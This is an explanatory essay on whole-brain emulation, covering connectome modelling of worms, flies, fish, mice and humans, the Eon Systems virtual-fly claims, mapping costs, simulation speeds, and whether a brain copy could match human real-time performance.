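*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with about 300 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand on printed images. An ordinary computer can run a model that size, so the worm seems a good first candidate for simulation.

The connectome doesn't show how the worm's neurons behave electrically. Most of them seem to send signals that rise and fall smoothly instead of spikes. To measure a neuron's electrical properties directly, researchers have to cut open the worm and hold it still. They can study only one or a few neurons at a time this way, so they have measured only part of what a model needs. They have also often missed gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons, because these are hard to see in the images used to map the connectome.

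The worm's neurons also communicate outside their synapses. Its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to neurons with no direct connection to the sender. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that included them. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took different routes from those the wiring predicted because of this signalling outside the synapses.

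Two worms of the same age can also differ in 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections, although mostly the same pairs of neurons touch in both. A model that combines one worm's wiring with another's activity may therefore match neither worm.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, produced a virtual worm that could crawl. Signals in its model ran only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm couldn't respond to what happened when it moved. BAAIWorm, from 2024, added signals from the body back to the nervous system, and its worm zigzags towards a chemical as a real one does. It includes only 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. Its developers checked five of them against electrical recordings, estimated the properties of the rest by grouping similar neurons, and adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled a real worm's. The model doesn't reproduce the rest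 of the worm's behaviour, such as learning to avoid a harmful smell.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Connection strengths are one of the main things modellers have to estimate. A connectome shows how many synapses join two neurons, but each synapse's effect depends on which chemical it releases, how many receptors are on the receiving neuron and what state those receptors are in. Ten synapses in one place may therefore have more effect than thirty in another, and electron microscope images show little of what causes the difference.

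Recordings of the living brain help, but often can't settle the strengths either. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, and C's response is

$$r_C = w_A r_A + w_B r_B,$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are how active A and B are, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the strengths of their connections to C. If A and B are always equally active, recordings reveal only the sum of the two strengths. A sum of 4 could come from 2 and 2, from 3 and 1, or from 5 and −1, where the minus sign means that B inhibits C. All three models fit the recordings perfectly but give different predictions for what happens when A is active alone. Researchers can find out by using light to activate A without B.

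A fly's 140,000 neurons make about 20 billion ordered pairs, too many to test this way. Pospisil and colleagues point out that only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, which leaves about 2 million to test. Testing only those pairs assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other. The worm experiments cast doubt on this, at least for animals that rely as heavily on neuropeptides as worms do.

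### Two tests of the fly's wiring

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues tested how much a connectome can predict when the modellers know almost nothing about the strengths. Their model covers about 127,400 neurons in the fly's brain and more than 50 million synapses. Input from other neurons raises or lowers each neuron's voltage, which leaks back towards its resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires. The strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is

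$$w_{ij} = W\, s_j\, n_{ij},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ and $s_j$ is +1 if neuron $j$ excites others or −1 if it inhibits them. Shiu and colleagues took the signs from earlier predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. $W$ is the same for the whole brain and was the only number they had to fit. They set it so that strong activity in the neurons that taste sugar would drive a motor neuron for extending the fly's mouthparts at about 80% of its maximum rate.

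They then activated taste and touch neurons in the model to see which other neurons would respond and which were needed for feeding and antenna cleaning. They checked the model's predictions by recording from neurons in real flies and switching neurons on or off. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. One new prediction was that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

That is impressive for a model with one fitted number, but the tests covered two circuits that researchers already understood well, and the team had used the feeding circuit to set $W$. The percentage also doesn't show how hard the predictions were. If most of the neurons tested play no part in feeding, a model that always predicted "no effect" would often be right. The model leaves out gap junctions and most effects of hormones and neuropeptides, and its neurons are silent until stimulated, unlike those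 in a living brain. Shiu is also a co-author of the report that gives the 91% figure.

Lappalainen and colleagues took a different approach to modelling the fly's visual system. This system repeats much the same circuit across the field of view, so they extended the wiring of a small region to build a model of about 45,000 neurons. They then trained the model to detect the direction and speed of movement in film clips. Training could change the strengths of connections between types of neuron, but not which neurons were connected.

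After training, the model's neurons responded in ways that earlier experiments had found in real flies. Some reacted to brightening and others to darkening, and the types called T4 and T5 responded to movement in particular directions. Zanichelli and colleagues give no overall success rate for these comparisons, but they report that the results depended strongly on having the correct wiring and the correct signs, which is good evidence that the connectome contributed. However, the method needs a task to train the model on, and the tasks that most of a brain performs are much harder to specify than the visual system's task of detecting motion.

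### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In early March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that works on brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the posts got millions of views.

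Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes the fly as a combination of existing parts, including Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints. Virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and food activates taste neurons. Every 15 milliseconds, the program updates the brain, reads the activity of a few output neurons, moves the body and calculates what the fly senses next.

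The connection between brain and body is the weakest part. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but Eon used only a handful, including two for steering and one for forward speed. The team set by hand how strongly each one affected the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then moved the legs, so the brain model influenced when the simulated fly walked, turned or cleaned itself but didn't coordinate its six legs. The visual model had little influence on what the fly did, and Eon calls its activity "decorative". The company also says the demonstration doesn't prove that wiring alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

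*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that neuroscientists asked how the brain could control the body without a model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and where the data were. These critics thought the technical account only strengthened the case against the claim that a fly had been uploaded.

Researchers at the University of Washington responded with an experiment, *The digital sphinx*. They connected a network based on the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body through an artificial network, which they trained with reinforcement learning. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. The worm's network stayed fixed during training, so only the artificial network learned, and it may have produced nearly all of the walking. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that the brain model behind it is accurate.

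The comparison with Eon isn't exact, because Eon set the links between brain and body by hand instead of training them. The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* also noted that the worm's nervous system produces rhythms and walking needs a rhythm, so the worm's wiring may have contributed something. One reviewer asked for the experiment to be repeated with the connections shuffled. If Eon's fly found food and cleaned itself just as well in the same test, its connectome would be contributing very little.

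Shiu's fly model has about 91% of the brain's 140,000 neurons, enough to meet the neuron threshold for an emulation in the report's original edition but not the stricter one in the later edition. It also distinguishes neurons by little more than whether they excite or inhibit others. Calling the fly an "upload" is a stronger claim, since the word normally means a copy of an individual, including what it has learned. Eon Systems says that learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that Shiu, who worked on the embodied fly, owns shares in the company.

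### Fish, mice and people

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can watch activity in most of the brain under a microscope. In one experiment they recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours, at about one picture a second, while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. Researchers have also imaged that fish's brain to map its wiring. Having both the activity and the wiring from one animal would avoid the worm modellers' problem of combining data from different individuals.

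Carboncopies lists the zebrafish among the animals with complete connectomes, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading was still under way in 2025 and might take a few more years. Partial maps have already been useful. A simple model based on the wiring of about 3,000 neurons correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position. Another model, based on recordings rather than a connectome, controlled a robot that used vision to hold its position in moving water.

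The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse and then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025 people had proofread just over 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from neurons.

Recording a whole mouse brain in this detail may not be possible. Tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single neurons only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Researchers will have to infer what most of the deeper neurons do from their shape, connections and chemistry.

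The Allen Institute and Japanese researchers ran a detailed simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, but they had to estimate much of the wiring because nobody has mapped the whole mouse cortex (Allen Institute, 2025). Simulations can also predict neural activity without any wiring data. One neural network learned from recordings of mouse visual neurons and could then predict their responses to new films.

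The best human sample is about a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons removed while treating epilepsy. It contains about 16,000 cells, and researchers had proofread 104 of them when they released the data. A Chinese simulation called Digital Twin Brain has 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain, but only 47.8 trillion synapses, while the human neocortex alone has about 164 trillion. The simulation's developers estimated its connections from brain scans that divide the brain into blocks three millimetres wide, so it doesn't reproduce the wiring of any actual person.

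### What a connectome would cost

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. Dividing each by the number of neurons gives the most that one neuron could cost, in dollars:

$$\frac{10^9}{7 \times 10^7} \approx 14, \qquad \frac{10^{11}}{8.6 \times 10^{10}} \approx 1.16.$$

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 a neuron in today's money and that recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 a neuron. At that rate, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion.

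On those figures, the cost has halved roughly every five years since 1986. At that rate, it would reach $14 around 2040 and $1.16 around 2059. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* instead shows the cost falling to about $1 by 2030, which would require it to halve every nine months. That would be a dramatic acceleration, even if the forty-year average hides faster recent progress.

Larger brains also have more tissue to image per neuron. A mouse brain has about eight times as much per neuron as a larval zebrafish brain, and a human brain has about 17 times as much. A price per neuron that researchers achieve with fish may therefore not carry over to mammals.

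Proofreading accounts for most of the cost. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion. That is about $3 to $4 a neuron for imaging and $100 to $300 for proofreading. Imaging would already fit within the $1 billion budget, but proofreading would have to become at least ten times cheaper.

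E11 Bio (2024) puts proofreading at more than 95% of the total cost. E11 has an interest in the problem, because it is developing a way to avoid most of this work. Its method gives neurons different combinations of proteins, so software can recognise that two fragments belong to the same neuron even when there is a gap between them. In a test on mouse tissue, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with this method as with a single colour, but the sample was only about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre.

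Manually proofreading a whole human brain is impractical. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron in the epilepsy patient's sample. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours at that rate, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people. It predicts that AI will reduce this quickly, and *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* says that experts are also optimistic about machine learning. The budget of $1.16 a neuron depends on these predictions being right.

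### Why data are the bottleneck

Even a cheap connectome would not show how strong the connections between neurons are. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. A single graphics chip can run a model of an insect's whole nervous system, but nobody has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each neuron from the others.

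Modelling even a brain as small as the worm's may take a lot of data. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the connectome. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The results suggest that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Knowing the wiring might reduce that number, though nobody has shown by how much.

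More data won't necessarily help if they are the wrong kind. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* argues that it is generally unclear which biological quantities to measure and in how much detail, and points to the Blue Brain Project as a warning. That project built a very detailed model of 4.2 million neurons in part of a rat's cortex, but had to guess the connections largely from which neurons came close to each other. Different combinations of settings could have produced similar activity, so a match with real recordings didn't show that the model produced that activity the way a real brain does.

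Zanichelli and colleagues propose using small animals first to find out which details matter. Researchers would record a worm, fish or fly, activate its neurons with light, and then map the same animal's wiring and chemistry. They could build a model with all the details, then remove them one at a time to see which ones the model needs. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that an emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost a few hundred million dollars at most and could arrive within a decade. The paper is also an appeal to potential funders, who might be less interested in a longer timetable.

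The same experiments could reveal a rule for predicting what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry, which researchers can't yet do reliably in any species. They might not need such a rule to model fly and fish brains, because they can measure much of the activity in those brains directly. They would need one for mice and people, because most of the neurons are too deep to record.

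## Whether a staged brain copy could reach human performance in real time

A perfect copy of a champion debater's brain would lose a live debate if the computer running it took a minute to simulate each second of brain activity. Nobody has such a copy, but researchers measure how fast computers can run large brain models, so the speed is easier to judge than the biology.

### How fast brain simulations run

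The real-time factor is the computing time divided by the biological time it simulates:

$$F = \frac{T_{\text{computer}}}{T_{\text{brain}}}.$$

At $F = 1$ the simulation runs in real time. At $F = 30$ it takes 30 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, and at $F = 0.5$ it runs twice as fast as the brain.

A simulation with an average real-time factor of 1 can still fall behind at the busiest moments, because neurons tend to fire in waves. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) points out that a true real-time simulator must process every spike within the time step in which it occurs. Falling behind could make a copied driver brake late, though it wouldn't affect someone studying the results afterwards.

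Many teams measure the speed of their simulations on the same model, a patch of cortex one millimetre square with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes this shared benchmark as encouraging better hardware. On SpiNNaker, a machine designed for simulating neurons, the model at first ran 20 times slower than real time, and by 2019 it ran in real time. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) then reported running it faster than real time on a single conventional machine. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the current record, 22.7 times faster than real time on four chips. That is only 11% faster than the previous record, from 2023,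 and researchers would like to reach 100 times faster than real time.

Moving data takes up most of the time. When a neuron in this model fires, the computer has to fetch the strength and delay of about 3,900 synapses and add a small number to the input of each receiving neuron. The additions are quick, but fetching the synapse data is slow because it is scattered across memory. Schöfmann and colleagues sped up the fetching by using chips that have memory beside every processing core. When they spread the same model over eight chips instead of four, it slowed to at most 15.6 times biological speed, presumably because more of the spikes had to travel between chips.

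Larger simulations run much more slowly:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Detail of each neuron | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of cortex | 77,000 | 300 million | One voltage | 0.044 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Up to 32 |
| Cerebellum at human scale | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | One voltage | 578 |
| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | One voltage | 65 to 119 |
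| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | One voltage | Not reported |

The University of Electro-Communications (2025) gives the size of the mouse model that ran on Fugaku, and GeekWire reports that simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* suggests using the model to study how seizures spread, which doesn't require it to run in real time. The cerebellum and Digital Twin Brain figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

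Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran the largest of these models on 11.2 million processor cores. The computation took a little under 50 minutes, but they don't report how much brain activity it covered. Their main difficulties were again memory and communication. Messages between processors averaged only 357 bytes, while network links work efficiently with several thousand bytes, so they bundled messages together. They also avoided storing most of the synapses. Because the model's detailed wiring is random and never changes, the program can regenerate each neuron's connections from a stored seed whenever that neuron fires. This saves a great deal of memory, but it wouldn't work for a copy of a particular person. No random seed would reproduce the connections that person had built up over a lifetime, and the copy would have to change them to learn.

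Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak computing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by only 1.4. If a simulation's speed grows by a factor $g$ every two years, the time it needs to reach real time is

$$\text{years} = \frac{2\ln F}{\ln g}.$$

Starting from the Digital Twin Brain's best factor of 65, that gives a wait of about 8 years if calculation is the limit, 18 if memory is, and 25 if the links between chips are. Better software or chips like those in the record run could shorten the wait, and more realistic neurons would lengthen it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern graphics chip could already do the arithmetic for a simple mouse brain model in real time. But the model would need one to two terabytes of memory, and such a chip has at most 288 gigabytes.

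### A one-second reply at a factor of 30

Suppose someone asks a ten-second question, and the person whose brain was copied would answer after one second of thought. At a factor of 30, the copy needs 30 seconds for that thought. It also has to hear the question. Speech at normal speed would reach the copy 30 times too fast, with the whole question over in a third of a second of the copy's own time. Testers would have to slow the sound down, so listening would take 300 seconds. If the question lasts $q$ seconds and the thought lasts $r$, the questioner waits for

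$$F(q + r) - q = 30 \times 11 - 10 = 320 \text{ seconds}$$

after finishing the question, which is more than five minutes.

The copy would be too slow to play fast games. A button press that takes a person 231 milliseconds would take the copy nearly seven seconds, and in that time the snake in RealtimeBench would move ten squares.

A language model can save time by writing a shorter train of thought, but a copied brain can't, because the computer must simulate every neuron just to keep the copy awake. If the test clock is paused while the computer works, however, the copy should do as well as its original, no matter how slowly the simulation runs.

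### The case for copying

People debate, drive and learn new games in real time, so a physical system can do all three. Nobody has comparable evidence that language models will ever do them all. A faithful brain copy would also get its skills together, including how to watch a screen, listen while talking and stop thinking when a car is coming. Developers are now trying to teach AI systems these skills separately.

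Copying a brain would probably also take less theory than designing a mind from scratch. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues that brain emulation depends more on technology and less on theoretical insight than other kinds of AI do. A locksmith can copy a key without understanding the lock, but has to know that the shape of the teeth matters and the colour of the metal doesn't. Neuroscientists don't yet know which details of a brain a copy must preserve, so copying one still requires some theory.

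Each animal along the way tests that theory. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a proposal for an "embodied Turing test", in which a virtual animal must explore new places, respond to threats and learn tasks indistinguishably from a living one. Such a test could run in real time, and a copied mouse that escaped a virtual cat at normal speed would have done something that many slow reasoning models can't.

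Copying could also avoid the slow progress from ordinary to exceptional ability. If the method worked on one human brain, it should work on a grandmaster's, and the copy would play like a grandmaster from the start. Current scanning methods destroy the brain, so the grandmaster would have to agree to a fatal scan or donate the brain after death.

### What a copied mouse would show

A mouse can't hold a conversation, so a working copy of a mouse brain wouldn't be even a small fraction of the way to matching a talented human debater. The copies would fail completely at conversation and debate until a human one worked, whereas language models have improved visibly at both from year to year.

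Supporters can reply that copying animals tests the method. If a laboratory could scan a mouse, build a copy from the scan and use it to predict correctly what the living mouse would have done, that would be strong evidence that a human copy was possible, even though mice can't speak. The same procedure might then work on a person, who has 1,200 times as many neurons.

A successful copy of an animal's brain would be evidence that a human copy could work, but how strong that evidence is depends on the animal. The hardest step is working out what neurons do when most of them are too deep to record. Copying a mouse brain would test most of that step, which copying a worm's or a fly's would leave untested. Even a successful mouse copy couldn't show whether a human copy would keep decades of memories or the ability to speak.

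Most current brain models also can't form lasting memories, because their connections are fixed. Henry Molaison, known for years as patient H.M., lost that ability in 1953 after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus. He could still hold a conversation but forgot it within minutes. A copy with fixed connections might manage a short live chat but fail at a day's work. His case only suggests this, since many connections in his brain could still change.

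Bostrom raises a different objection: long before anyone could copy a whole brain, researchers might understand enough of how it works to build a new kind of AI from the parts they understand. He calls this neuromorphic AI, and it need not share the values or personality of any human being. Someone who wants a copy of a person would consider that a failure, but it would still be another route to an AI that can match people in real time.

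Little suggests so far that emulation research is close to producing such an AI. The 2026 analysis that put proofreading a human brain at 300 billion hours estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. That figure is a rough guess, since a single useful discovery could make it far too low.

### Three meanings of "incremental"

In his book *Robot*, from the late 1990s, Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to have roughly the abilities of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. He expected them to match these abilities without copying the brains behind them.

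Moravec based the computing requirements on the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye. He reckoned that it processes about a million points of an image ten times a second, and that a computer needs around 100 instructions for each. That comes to a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so it would need

$$10^9 \times 10^5 = 10^{14} \text{ instructions a second.}$$

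A single high-end AI chip now performs roughly that many calculations a second, so the hardware arrived well before 2040. The abilities came in a different order from the one on his ladder of animals. AI systems beat the world's best programmers in contests, but no robot can look after itself in a strange building as well as a mouse can. Moravec himself wrote in 1988 that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The ladder has therefore been a poor guide to how close machines are to any particular human skill.

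A second approach replaces or models one brain region at a time. This is useful for studying real-time performance because the rest of the brain keeps running and the new part has to keep up. The most successful neural prosthesis, the cochlear implant, has given some hearing to more than a million people. It uses up to about two dozen electrodes to stimulate the nerve that runs from the ear to the brain. But it replaces part of the ear rather than part of the brain, and the user's brain has to learn to understand the signals.

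Replacing part of the brain itself is much harder. In 2015 Roni Hogri and colleagues blocked part of the cerebellum's function in anaesthetised rats and used an electronic model to replace it. The model learned a simple reflex, making a rat blink at a tone that had come before a puff of air. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tested a model of the hippocampus in people who already had electrodes in their brains for epilepsy treatment. The model predicted the patterns of activity that went with successful remembering, and stimulating the brain with those patterns improved performance on memory tests by about 35%. The patients still had their own hippocampus, so the device assisted it without replacing it.

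Other implants read signals from the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Neuralink's implant, which has 1,024 electrodes, has let people with paralysis control a cursor at up to 8 bits a second. That is close to the 10 bits a second at which people typically act. But the implant only passes on decisions that a living brain has made, so its speed doesn't show that anyone can copy the part of the brain that makes those decisions. So far, researchers have produced useful repairs and one small replacement, but nobody has joined several artificial regions into a system that thinks.

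The third approach borrows single mechanisms for ordinary AI and has the best record. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed an image-recognition network based on discoveries about the visual cortex, and its descendants became the standard way for computers to recognise images. Cameras modelled loosely on the retina report only the points where the brightness has changed, so they can send data without first capturing a whole picture. In 2020 Davide Falanga and colleagues used them on a drone that could detect an approaching object and begin to dodge in 3.5 milliseconds. The robot model GR00T N1 borrows its division into fast and slow parts from psychology instead.

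This approach is incremental because each mechanism borrowed from the brain can improve live performance without the others. The Allen Institute hopes that work on emulation will also make AI more accurate and quicker to learn. But borrowing doesn't guarantee human-level performance, which may depend on mechanisms that engineers don't yet understand and so can't copy.

### A match, a faster mind or a larger workforce

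A faithful human copy at a factor of 1 would match its original in real time, but not outthink them, provided it had a suitable body or screen and could still learn. At a factor of 0.1, it could do ten minutes' thinking in one minute, an advantage only in speed. A thousand copies working at once would outwork people, but they would share the same blind spots, so if one couldn't solve a problem, the others often couldn't either.

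The economist Robin Hanson describes a world of such copies in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects employers to make many copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people and typically run the copies about a thousand times faster than a human brain. Many would exist for only a few hours to do one task. A talented human in that world would face many copies that were as talented as anyone alive and worked faster.

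Present hardware couldn't run them at Hanson's thousandfold speed. Simulations usually advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. If processors have to exchange spikes at every step, running $N$ times faster than real time leaves them $100/N$ microseconds per step. On the supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop across the network. That delay alone would limit such a simulation to about 93 times real time, even if the calculations took no time. Reaching Hanson's speed would require hardware that keeps far more of the brain close together.

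The 2026 analysis estimates a much lower speed, perhaps one to five times human speed. One copy would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips at roughly $2 an hour each, or $40,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, the equivalent of one hour of human thinking would cost $8,000, against about $200 for a skilled worker. The analysis used the AI model Claude for many of these calculations, and the number of chips could easily be half or double the central estimate. Falling chip prices would make copies cheaper, but they would make ordinary AI cheaper too.

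### When a human copy might arrive

Forecasts of brain emulation have failed before. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, said a working artificial human brain was possible within ten years. His project later modelled part of a rat's cortex. Futurism reports that researchers at Germany's Jülich Research Centre now plan to join models of smaller brain regions on the supercomputer JUPITER. They say it can handle a network with about as many neurons as the human cortex, but such a simulation wouldn't copy the wiring of any particular person's brain.

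The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly within three to eight years, and a human one probably in a few decades. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding could bring those dates forward. Some delays would remain, because researchers would still have to prepare tissue and check the copies against living animals over long periods.

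The 2026 analysis concludes that human emulation is unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence, which its author expects within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Even if such an AI appeared tomorrow, the author thinks producing a human emulation would take at least six months, and more plausibly over a year. AI could speed up software development and neuron tracing, but the scanning and animal tests would still take time.

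Whether human-level AI or a human brain copy comes first depends heavily on the forecast for AI. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, the copy will almost certainly come later. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming human-level AI arrives this century. The estimate of "a few decades" for a human copy, counted from 2026, covers much the same period, so the two could arrive close together. Emulation would still have to overcome its biological problems on schedule, while AI systems already match people at some live tasks.
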